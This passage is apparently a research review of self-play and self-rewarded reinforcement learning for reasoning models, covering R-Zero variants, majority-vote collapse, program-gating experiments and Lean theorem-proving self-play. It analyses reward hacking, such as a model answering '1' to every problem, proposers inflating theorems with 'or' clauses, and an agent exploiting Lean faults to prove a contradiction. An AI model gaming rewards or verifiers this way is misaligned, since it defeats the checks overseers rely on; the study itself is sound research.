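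The choice of reward therefore mattered as much as the documents did. This is surprising because a similar change of target made little difference when Chae and colleagues tried it in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Such comparisons usually rest on one run each, so a difference of about a point may be due to chance.

### A small set of human examples

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, keep R-Zero's vote but add a little human material. Their system, R-Few, draws on about 2,300 or 11,600 examples, which are 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes between zero and five of these examples. Several examples pull it towards the kind of questions people ask, while with none it works as R-Zero does.

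| Average over nine benchmarks | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on the full collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the examples slightly outperformed a system that used all of them, but it performed much worse than that system on the smaller model.

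It is hard to tell how R-Few's examples helped, because the proposer sees them and the solver also trains on them directly, with double weight. Their answers don't depend on a vote, so some of the improvement could come from ordinary training on good answers rather than from better self-written questions. Showing the examples only to the proposer would test this.

The smaller gains are also close to the variation between runs. Liu et al. and Yu et al. both ran R-Zero on the same 4-billion-parameter model. On the nine benchmarks they share, Liu's run averages 46.6 and Yu's 48.2. This 1.6-point difference is nearly as large as the 1.7 points R-Few gained over R-Zero using 1% of the examples. On the larger model, both R-Zero runs average 53.7, which makes R-Few's 3-point gain there more credible.

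### Rewarding rarely visited topics

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes Prism, which divides mathematics into regions and gives the proposer extra reward for writing questions in neglected ones. To define the regions, Mishra converted about 12,500 human-written competition problems from the MATH dataset into embeddings, then sorted them into 128 clusters with a standard clustering method. The clusters stay fixed during training. Prism assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count of the questions in each, gradually giving older ones less weight.

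The reward multiplies a score for difficulty by a bonus for rarity:

reward = (1 − |*p* − 0.75| ÷ 0.4) × (1 + 5 × e^(−*n* ÷ *m*))

As in R-Zero, *p* is the share of attempts that agree with the majority. The count for the question's cluster is *n*, and *m* is the average count over all 128 clusters. The reward is zero if *p* is below 0.5 or above 0.9.

If five of eight attempts agree, *p* is 0.625 and the difficulty score is 1 − 0.125 ÷ 0.4 = 0.6875. If the question falls in a cluster with half the average number of visits, e^(−0.5) is about 0.607, and the bonus is 1 + 5 × 0.607 = 4.03. The reward is 0.6875 × 4.03, or about 2.77. In a cluster with three times the average number of visits, e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bonus is 1.25, and the reward for the same level of agreement is 0.86.

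Rarity can outweigh difficulty in this formula. A question with *p* at 0.5 scores only 0.375 for difficulty, but in the neglected cluster it scores 1.51 overall, more than the 1.25 for a question of ideal difficulty in the crowded cluster.

Questions from the untrained model covered 89 of the 128 clusters, compared with 65 after R-Zero's training and 107 after Prism's. The untrained model's habits don't fully explain why R-Zero's questions were so narrow, since its training reduced coverage. One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, more than a third of the sample, and nearly all of them were about when one polynomial divides another.

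Mishra prints five of these, which are minor variations on one template and illustrate both of R-Zero's weaknesses. One is to find the smallest *n* such that *x*ⁿ + 1 is divisible by *x*² + *x* + 1. No such *n* exists, but a vote could still produce a number as the answer. In another, the answer is to be given "modulo 1000" even though it is 2.

Prism's printed questions cover geometry, algebra and counting. One asks for the arrangements of MATHEMATICS in which no two vowels are adjacent, the same question that Li and colleagues had used as an example of repetition. A proposer can cover the problem space evenly and still produce the most familiar problem in each region.

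### Whether variety caused the gains

Prism scored higher than R-Zero, R-Few, SPICE and the Absolute Zero Reasoner on six of seven mathematics benchmarks. It beat R-Zero by 4 points on AMC, a set of high-school competition problems, and by 1.4 points on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems from the same source as Prism's map. These results don't establish that Prism's wider coverage produced its higher scores, and there are specific reasons to doubt that it did.

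Prism also changed the difficulty target. R-Zero trains on questions where 30% to 70% of the attempts agree, and Prism on those where 50% to 90% do. Larger majorities are generally more reliable, so Prism's solver may have learned from more accurate answers.

The map could also have helped because its clusters come from MATH. The rarity bonus therefore steers the proposer towards topics that MATH covers, which overlap with what the benchmarks test. Mishra acknowledges that Prism is therefore not free of outside data, and that the coverage figures use the same clusters that the proposer was rewarded for visiting. A separate measure, such as Li and colleagues' code comparison, would be a fairer test of variety.

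The ablations, in which Mishra removed one change at a time, provide some evidence, but not much. All use MATH-500, where one problem is worth 0.2 points. The new reward alone raised the score from 79.6 to 80.5, or about four problems. Prism's other change, starting each round's proposer from the latest solver, lowered the score to 79.1 when used alone. The two changes together gave 81.0. The result also depends on the weight of the rarity bonus, which is 5 in the formula above. With a weight of 1 or 8, the score was below R-Zero's, and with 3 it was only 0.2 points above. Choosing the best weight on the test itself inflates the final score somewhat.

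Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline scores as a new run under matched conditions, but all seven are identical to Huang and colleagues' published scores to two decimal places. A new run would almost certainly differ somewhere. If they are the published scores, Prism had the advantage of more training, with four rounds of 20 solver steps against R-Zero's three rounds of 15.

A convincing test would hold difficulty, label accuracy and the amount of training constant, and vary only how varied the questions are. R-Diverse comes closer to this than Prism, because it keeps R-Zero's difficulty target and training schedule and reports results after three rounds as well as five. After three rounds, it scored 1.6 points higher than R-Zero on the smaller model and 0.7 points higher on the larger one.

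### What each remedy brings from outside

The gains below are for the 4-billion-parameter model. They come from different sets of benchmarks, so they don't rank the systems.

| System | Brought in from outside the loop | Where the answers come from | Points above R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Diverse | Two models that write and compare code | Majority vote | 3.5, on 7 mathematics tests |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | The documents | 5.4, on 11 mixed tests |
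| R-Few (5%) | About 11,600 human questions and answers | Majority vote, plus the human answers | 2.5, on 9 mixed tests |
| Prism | A map made from 12,500 human problems | Majority vote | 2.6, on 7 mathematics tests |

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, argue that self-written tasks are useful only while they remain diverse, solvable and relevant. R-Diverse and Prism mainly address diversity. Prism's map and R-Few's examples also bear on relevance, because both draw on problems that people chose. Neither R-Diverse nor Prism adds information about which answers are correct, so both could in principle produce a wide range of questions with wrong labels. R-Few has correct answers for its human examples but still relies on majority vote for the questions it writes.

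SPICE is the only method here in which the solver has no influence on the answer it is graded against. It also produces varied problems without a reward for variety, because the training code picks documents at random and the proposer has to write about whatever it receives. The model can't narrow the range of documents it is given, whatever it learns to do with them. However, someone has to choose the collection, and the results with mathematical and general documents show how much that choice matters.

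*J-Zero* (2026) instead trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, again starting from no data. A learned judge might catch errors that a vote misses. But when the judge is trained inside the loop, its mistakes can develop along with those of the models it grades, so checking whether it is improving still requires an outside standard. Huang and colleagues likewise could tell that their labels were getting worse only by checking them against models that had taken no part in the training.

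## Controlled experiments on which problems are admitted and how answers are rewarded

R-Zero's scores fell after a few rounds, but its problems, answer key and proposer were all changing at once, so the cause is hard to isolate. Two groups simplified the question by removing the proposer. They used fixed sets of human-written mathematics problems, hid the answers, and rewarded the model when its own answers to the same problem agreed. A third group then put the proposer back and varied the rule for admitting problems and the rewards separately.

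### Rewarding agreement on a fixed problem set

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At each step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the model's most common answer to that problem. For comparison, they repeated the training with rewards based on the true answers. They used three problem sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection taken mostly from a competition-training website.

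At its best, the model trained on its own votes scored about twice as high as the starting model on competition problems it had not seen. When the training problems came from MATH or AIME, its best score roughly matched that of a model trained on true answers. When they came from DAPO, it reached about 75% of what training on true answers achieved. Its score on DAPO training peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, before the model had completed one full pass of about 1,090 steps, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. With MATH, the decline came only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps.

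After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with "1" and a few random words around it. Always answering "1" earns the maximum reward of 1.0, while a solver that gives the right answer in 20 of its 32 attempts, with its other answers scattered, earns an average of 0.625. This is one of the clearest cases of self-gaming in the modern literature, and it happened without a proposer.

One remedy was to keep the labels constant during training. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every problem, then trained against the stored results. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with refreshed votes. Many of the stored labels must have been wrong, but a solver that always answers 1 is rewarded only on problems whose stored label is 1. Refreshing the vote during training therefore added risk with little visible benefit.

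Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse for three full passes. It made little difference whether the easy problems were selected using the true answers or by how often the starting model's repeated answers to the same problem matched. A 14-billion-parameter model likewise collapsed on the full set and stayed stable on the easy third.

The collapse came with sudden jumps in agreement and in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's word-by-word predictions have moved from the starting model's. Both can be tracked without an answer key. High agreement alone is not a reliable warning, because on the easy problems it quickly settled around 0.9 in runs that stayed healthy. A small answer key is more dependable. Setting aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, would have been enough to stop training close to the peak.

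### Other self-rewards, and what the vote amplifies

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, checked whether the collapse was specific to voting. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on DAPO with the majority vote and with four rewards for confidence, which depend on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. All five raised scores at first and lowered them later, but they failed in different ways:

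- The majority vote and a reward called self-certainty declined gradually.
- Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in an answer led to very short answers. Ten words at a probability of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, and a hundred words to less than 0.0001.
- Two rewards based on average uncertainty per word led to repetitive text, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

He and colleagues also varied four training settings for each reward. Performance eventually declined under nearly every combination, and even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

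Their explanation is that these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Suppose a share *p* of its attempts give the majority answer. In the idealized version of one update, the share becomes

new *p* = *p* × *w* ÷ (*p* × *w* + 1 − *p*)

where *w* is greater than 1 and depends on how tightly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior. With *w* = 2, a share of 0.40 grows to 0.57, then 0.73, then 0.84. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. He and colleagues looked for the same effect by training on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases the model became surer of the answer it already gave. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

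The formula assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout, which is a fair approximation only when one answer starts well ahead. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when two answers start close together. They trained small models on multiple-choice questions with ten options until one letter reached a probability of 95%. With only a handful of votes per step, the second-placed answer can move ahead by chance, and the reward then widens its lead. In one of their simulated examples, the answer that starts second wins 30% of the time. They kept training on 1,792 questions after one letter had reached 95%, and the model's answer changed on none of them.

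Hwang and colleagues also estimated each question's outcome before training, using the model's starting probabilities and how an update to one answer would change the others. These estimates outperformed a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. People could use them to find the questions that are still open and most worth labelling by hand, although the method so far covers only one-letter answers. TTRL-Guard, described in a survey by Yang and colleagues, intervenes during training when a correct answer is about to disappear from the vote.

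### Why larger problem sets were less stable

He and colleagues' most surprising result was that training remained stable on sets of 128 or fewer problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. They tested sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always training for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. In repeated runs, training never collapsed on the 32-problem set and always collapsed on the 512-problem set.

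With 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times. Its attempts at each problem soon all give the same answer, and it can learn nothing more from the reward. When He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, scores on other competition problems still improved. They suggest that becoming more decisive helps on any problem where the model already leans towards the right answer. Early gains from training on majority votes are therefore weak evidence that the votes are correct.

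*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the effect of problem-set size. Some of a model's parameters mostly affect one problem, while others affect all of them, for example by making the model more likely to answer "1" in general. In a set of *N* problems, each problem gets 1/*N* of the training, but every problem can shift the shared tendency. Doubling the set therefore halves the speed at which the model settles on an answer to each problem, while the shared tendency grows as fast as before. If the individual answers settle first, they resist the shared tendency. Otherwise, the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

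For problems with two possible answers and three votes each, Ding derives the average push towards the majority as *F*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the model's starting probability for its preferred answer. This push is largest, at about 0.096, when *p* is near 0.79. The critical number of problems is then roughly

2.6 ÷ (λ² × ln(0.096 ÷ *F*(*p*)))

where λ is the strength of the shared leaning and 2.6 comes from simulations. If λ is 0.1, a model that starts 60% sure of its answers collapses above about 370 problems, and one that starts 70% sure above about 1,900. Above 79%, no set is large enough to cause collapse in this simplified model. This would explain why Shafayat and colleagues could train on the easiest third of DAPO, which has about 5,800 problems, when He and colleagues saw collapse with 512. The easy problems were the ones on which the model already agreed with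 itself.

Ding tested the mechanism on a small neural network that judged whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. When the network's design cancelled out any shared leaning, it never collapsed. Adding the leaning back made collapse return, and with the strongest leaning nearly every run collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared leaning causes collapse, but the theory was less useful for predicting it. Ding trained the network briefly on true answers and used it to forecast, before the voting began, whether a run would collapse. The forecasts were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

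In another of Ding's tests, a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled into a different pattern unrelated to the task. Monitoring for identical answers would have missed this failure. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also traces the collapse to parameters that many problems share, and proposes blocking updates to the final answer so that training changes only the reasoning before it. Ding's result is a reason to test such fixes for accuracy as well as for the variety of answers.

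The starting model also affects how soon collapse comes. He et al. recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards matched the rewards that true answers would have given. Across seven models, this ranged from step 14 to step 195, and the models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training with true answers.

### Seven combinations of gate and reward

All the problems so far had a definite answer because people wrote them, but a proposer can also write problems that have no definite answer. Pu and colleagues studied this with a modified version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, using a single 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver. The model had to predict what a Python function prints. Training began with a seed pool of 32 programs and ran for up to 700 steps.

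They varied three things:

- The gate was on or off. When on, it admitted a program only if it ran and printed the same thing twice. When off, it admitted anything the training code could parse.
- The solver earned its reward either for matching Python's output or for agreement. Under the agreement reward, each of 16 attempts earned the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If ten said 7, four said 8 and two said 9, they earned 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.
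- The proposer earned 1 minus the solve rate over eight attempts. The training code calculated this rate either from Python's output or from the output that the proposer itself claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 2), y) gives 5 when x is 3 and y is 4. Every valid expression has exactly one value, and the model had not seen the language before.

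The table gives accuracy after training. The starting model scored about 0.14 on the Python test and 0.53 on the toy one.

| Gate | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
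| Off | Its own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate accounted for almost all of the difference in scores. With it, runs rewarded for agreement scored only 4 points lower than runs rewarded for correct answers. Without it, every run's score fell below 0.01, far below the model's starting score. The ungated runs also collapsed on two related tests, working out a program's input and writing code.

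The toy results are less clear-cut. The test had 150 expressions, so sampling alone gives each score a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The gated runs' gains of 7 to 10 points are therefore fairly weak evidence of learning, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be sampling error. One ungated run scored 0.58, close to the gated runs, so the gate clearly mattered here only when the solver was rewarded for agreement.

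Chen and colleagues' survey summarizes the experiment as showing that collapse is the default when either the gate or the link to true answers fails. The table doesn't support the claim about the link to true answers, since both gated runs with an agreement reward stayed stable. But those runs did use outside information, because programs were admitted based on running them in Python. R-Zero's gate relies on the solver's own votes, so this result gives little reason to expect the same protection from it.

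### Two routes to collapse

When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts and the gate was off, the attempts converged on the same wrong answers. Pu and colleagues measured this as the solver's agreement reward minus its true accuracy. In Python, this gap reached almost 1.0, its maximum, within about 200 steps. The solver could not recover after that, because all 16 attempts earned the same reward of 1 and training had no differences to learn from.

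Under an agreement reward, bad problems can earn high rewards and so have a large influence on training. Once the solver has a stock answer, a meaningless problem on which every attempt gives that answer earns a reward of 1, while a sound problem on which 12 of 16 attempts are right earns those attempts only 0.75.

The second route affected solvers that were rewarded for matching Python's output. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change from run to run or depended on side effects. For example, a program that prints a set of four words might print them in any of 24 orders. Even a solver that understands the program perfectly will usually predict a different order from the one in the answer key. Such programs can't be written in the toy language, and these solvers stayed near their starting level there.

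An unreliable answer key would more easily explain why a solver stopped learning than why its score fell from 0.14 to almost zero. The proposer's reward may also have contributed. Unlike the usual learnability reward, Pu and colleagues' formula gives the maximum reward for a problem on which every attempt fails. Since the proposer and solver are the same model, training that rewards unanswerable programs could have damaged the solver. Repeating the experiment with separate models for the two roles would show whether it did.

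### Faster collapse with a better-informed proposer

In the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver collapsed sooner when the proposer was judged by true outputs than when it was judged by its own claimed outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". The result is surprising because a proposer judged by its own claims can earn the full reward by claiming a false output that no solver will match.

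They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge. The solver had no access to the truth, and its reward still depended only on whether its attempts agreed. Checking only the proposer against the truth may therefore do nothing to improve the solver.

This explanation should be treated with caution. Elsewhere in the same paper, Pu and colleagues say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which suggests the opposite. The gate also admits only clean programs, and there was no collapse with the gate on. In the toy language, the better-informed proposer's run ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The paradox is based on the speed of one pair of runs, and repeating them with different random seeds would be an easy way to check it.

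### A gate that leaks

Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested imperfect ones. Using the version with an agreement reward and a proposer judged by its own claims, they gave each program that failed the check a fixed probability of being admitted, and varied that probability from 0 to 100%.

At a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the separate test of predicting outputs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A theorem about noisy verifiers on fixed problems predicts failure only at a much higher leak. Pu and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the loop, in which bad problems also influence what the proposer writes next.

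Someone watching only the average score could have missed the collapse. At the 40% leak, the average over several kinds of problem was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the skill the system was practising had almost disappeared. Gains in other skills can hide such a loss. If scores on three tests go from 14%, 30% and 50% to 0%, 38% and 61%, their average rises from 31% to 33%. The average looked abnormal only next to the 0.619 reached in the run with no leak, and a team training a single system has no such run for comparison. Separate scores for each kind of problem would have revealed the failure, and the gap on the training problems gave a much earlier warning.

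The percentages don't transfer directly to other systems, because they measure the share of failed programs that get through, while the damage presumably depends on how much of the training pool is bad. Suppose the proposer writes 100 programs. If 10 are valid, a 5% leak admits about 4.5 bad ones, which make up nearly a third of what enters the pool. If 90 are valid, bad programs make up less than 1% at the same leak rate. A tolerable leak can therefore become serious if the proposer gets worse during training, even though the gate hasn't changed.

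Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak, to test whether the leak was harmful only early on. The run scored about as well as a fully gated one until step 400, but it fell to 0.420 at step 450, against 0.674, and scored 0.481 at step 500, against 0.686. The damage took at least 250 steps to appear, so a short trial would have made the looser gate look safe. A run with a 5% leak from the beginning did much better, with late scores averaging 0.668. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell whether a late leak is more harmful or results vary a lot between runs.

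### When almost nothing gets through

The strict gate gave the best scores, but the system still stopped improving. In the run that used true outputs throughout, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It then rose more slowly as the solver reworked old ones, and stopped rising at about step 440. In the strict version of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the pool late in training.

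Loosening the gate didn't help. The share of problems that qualified stayed flat up to a leak of 20%, and rose only in runs where the solver had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that too few problems qualified because too few were at the right difficulty for the solver, although their definition of the gate mentions only whether a program runs and gives the same output each time. They suggest occasionally adding outside problems. The later system in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* also has a strict gate. But any gate can only select from what the proposer writes. In long runs in formal theorem proving, training has since declined even when every problem was valid.

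The stagnation may also help explain why the experiments conflict. Agreement rewards eventually caused collapse on human-written competition problems, even though these have definite answers, as the gate requires. Pu and colleagues' gated runs used the same kind of reward and did not collapse. If almost no new problems were arriving, the solver was practising on a nearly fixed pool, and the pools that He and colleagues found stable were small and fixed.

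A simpler possibility is that the gated runs ended too soon. They lasted 700 steps of 8 problems each, or 5,600 attempts if each group of 16 answers counts as one. By the same count, Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 attempts and then collapsed. Pu and colleagues describe a strict gate as sufficient for stability, but they tested it on one small model and for fewer attempts than preceded that collapse.

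## Long training runs in formal theorem proving

Pu and colleagues' gated runs stayed stable, but they were short, and by the end almost no new problems were passing the gate. Formal theorem proving allows much longer runs with a stricter check. The problems are theorems written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

### What Lean checks

The proposer writes only the statement of a theorem. The solver writes a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. This requires no answer key, whereas R-Zero took its answers from a majority vote, which could be wrong. If the statement is false, no valid proof exists, so every attempt fails and a learnability reward gives the proposer nothing. When such a system stops improving, the cause should therefore be the choice of problems or how the solver learns from them, rather than errors in checking the proofs.

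However, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a flaw in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let some invalid proofs pass, including at least three from the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models. The main experiment below starts from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and uses Lean 4.15.0, so it may have rewarded some invalid proofs. This would inflate the number of solved theorems, probably by a similar amount in each variant of the experiment.

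Later versions of Lean had deeper faults. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three faults found by AI testing, including one that an OpenAI agent had used to produce two separate proofs of a contradiction. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses a stricter check, accepting a proof only if a tool called Comparator confirms that it proves exactly the intended statement from permitted axioms. People must still trust Comparator, the isolated environment it runs in, and Lean's small central checker, the kernel.

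A correct proof is little evidence that the theorem was worth proving. Any claim about a whole number that is both odd and even is provable, for example, because there is no such number.

### STP and its filters

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained one model to write and prove theorems, starting from about 89,000 statements without proofs. Most of these were too hard to learn from directly. At one point in a version that used the proof checker Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements succeeded. By contrast, the model proved at least 47% of the theorems it had written.

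The proposer takes a theorem that the solver has already proved and a lemma from its proof, and writes a related theorem. The solver attempts the new theorem 32 times. The proposer then trains on the theorems that the solver proved one to eight times, provided the proof used the lemma.

Dong and Ma found that difficulty alone did not keep the problems useful. In early runs, the proposer wrote mostly algebraic manipulations, even when the starting theorems included number theory. They then gave more weight to new theorems that resembled the statements still unproved. They also added an "elegancy filter", which discards the 20% of theorems with the shortest proofs relative to statement length, because a long statement with a short proof is often complicated only on the surface.

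With these filters, STP proved 28.5% of its main collection of statements, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. Some odd theorems still passed the filters. One example that Dong and Ma print states that dividing *x*ⁿ − 1 by *x* − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the theorem is true but strangely weak.

An earlier system, Minimo, drifted towards complexity as STP did. Chen and Li (2026) note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that Minimo also wrote longer and more complicated theorems instead of deeper ones.

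### A third role

Bailey and colleagues, who include Dong and Ma, studied what happens when self-play continues for much longer. They counted how many of a fixed set of target theorems the system had proved at least once. The targets were computer translations of ordinary mathematics, and such translations are sometimes false. When Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements from their own collection, they judged 13 to be unprovable.

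Bailey and colleagues removed target theorems that existing provers found easy and those whose negation a prover could prove. They then drew 5,000 of the remaining theorems at random and had a language model remove the ones it judged false, which left 3,323. Some unprovable theorems may remain, so the highest possible score is unknown and could be below 100%.

Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, has three roles, each starting from the same 7-billion-parameter prover:

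- The proposer sees one unsolved target and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
- The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem.
- The Guide, a language-model judge, rates how relevant each new theorem is to its target and how clearly it is stated.

The proposer and solver learn throughout the run as separate models. The Guide stays frozen.

### The reward

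The proposer's reward is the product of two terms:

reward = solve-rate term × Guide term

The solve-rate term is 1 minus the solve rate, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

The Guide gives three ratings: relevance from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide term is zero. Otherwise it is

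relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 8.

Suppose the target is the background section's theorem about the sides of a triangle. The first proposal below assumes that the sides are ordered by length. The Guide rates its relevance 4 and finds that it has a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions, so the Guide term is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The second is a neat fact about prime numbers, with a relevance of 1. The third joins six loosely related claims with "or", which gives it a complexity of 4. The ratings are invented for illustration, and none of the three proposals is among the easiest in its batch.

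| Proposed theorem | Proofs in 8 attempts | Solve-rate term | Guide term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with ordered sides | 2 | 0.75 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Fact about primes | 1 | 0.875 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Six claims joined by "or" | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

The triangle theorem would rank last on the solve-rate term alone, but it ranks first with the Guide. The training code then rescales the rewards so that the lowest in each batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

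The fact about primes earns two-thirds as much as the triangle theorem, although it is unrelated to the target. Up to three of the Guide's eight points depend on form alone, so the formula only partly enforces relevance.

### What the long run achieved

In its main run, Self-Guided Self-Play went through the target theorems more than 230 times. It proved more of them than ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained the same solver only on the targets. In 8 million attempts, it proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training had failed to prove in 4 million. Some of this difference may come from the larger number of attempts, but self-play made progress on these theorems from the start.

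After about 200 rounds, the small model had also proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover. The comparison favors the small model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target, while the large one made only four.

Bailey and colleagues also checked whether the new theorems helped with the targets they were written for. They looked at the last 300 targets the system solved. As each came closer to being solved, a growing share of the theorems written for it were suitable for training. This would fit with the theorems being useful steps, but a solver that was getting better at everything would produce much the same pattern. The comparisons with parts of the system removed are stronger evidence that the theorems helped.

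### Without the Guide

In one comparison, the proposer still saw the unsolved targets, but its reward included only the solve-rate term. After about 4 million attempts, it began to produce many more theorems that the solver could prove and learn from. These extra theorems did not improve results on the targets.

More than 80% of the theorems now had conclusions made of claims joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The average conclusion had grown to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' level.

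Statements that join claims with "or" may earn such high rewards because they are true if any one claim is true, so adding claims makes an impossible problem less likely. If each claim has a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others, at least one of six will be true about 95% of the time. The solver still has to find the right claim, which keeps the solve rate low. The proposer therefore gets problems that are hard but seldom impossible, which the solve-rate term rewards. The solver mostly practices picking out the provable claim, a skill that few of the targets require.

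The share of "or" conclusions rose steeply in a run that rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, and stayed low when the reward also counted clarity. This contrast makes it a better-documented case of self-gaming than the copied programs in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. It is also at least partly a degenerate curriculum, since the additional problems earned reward without improving the solver on the targets.

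The low share of "or" conclusions in the full system is less informative on its own, because the Guide is instructed to penalize them. The number of targets solved is a fairer measure, because the proposer could not raise it by changing its style.

Each round involved about 27,000 to 53,000 attempts, so the change came between round 75 and round 150. A trial that ended after 50 rounds would have given no reason to add a Guide. R-Zero's published runs lasted only a handful of rounds, though each of its rounds involved much more training.

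### Without targets, without training and without variety

In a second comparison, the proposer's prompt left out the targets and asked for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics. This version did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, although it produced plenty of theorems at a suitable difficulty. It also lacked the Guide, so the fair comparison is with the run that had targets but no Guide. That run clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that most of the improvement came from showing the proposer what the solver needs to prove.

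A frozen proposer cannot learn to exploit anything. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses one when it trains on a particular hard problem. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the frozen proposer helped at first, but as fewer useful problems remained, training became little more than ordinary reinforcement learning.

The frozen version also did worse over the whole run than the version without the Guide, even though that version's proposer ended up writing tangled theorems. Stopping the proposer's training to prevent gaming therefore hurt performance more than the gaming did, at least on this set of theorems.

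The solver can also cause a failure. In most runs, it learned from correct proofs of problems it solved in at most half its attempts. Bailey and colleagues also tried CISPO, which compares the attempts at each problem with one another. With this method, the solver's proofs quickly lost variety, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner's answers did in Chae and colleagues' rerun.

This left the proposer with little reward, because eight nearly identical proofs tend to all pass or all fail. With CISPO, the final result was essentially the same with or without the proposer and the Guide. A better gate or a better Guide would not have fixed this.

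### How much the Guide added

To compare runs of different lengths, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved:

share solved after *C* attempts = *R* + (*A* − *R*) ÷ (1 + (*M* ÷ *C*)ᴮ)

Here *R* is the share solved at the start, *M* is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway to its ceiling, and *B* controls how sharply it rises. The ceiling *A* estimates the share the system would solve if training continued indefinitely.

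The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. The full system's ceiling was about 7 points above that of ordinary reinforcement learning, so more than three-quarters of the gain remained without the Guide.

Bailey and colleagues checked the curve by refitting it to random halves of the data from the main run. The ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The Guide's effect exceeds that threshold, but not by much. If each ceiling is uncertain by about 1.1 points and the errors are independent, the difference is uncertain by about 1.6 points, as large as the effect itself. In another check, leaving out the last 30% of the data lowered the ceiling by 1.6%.

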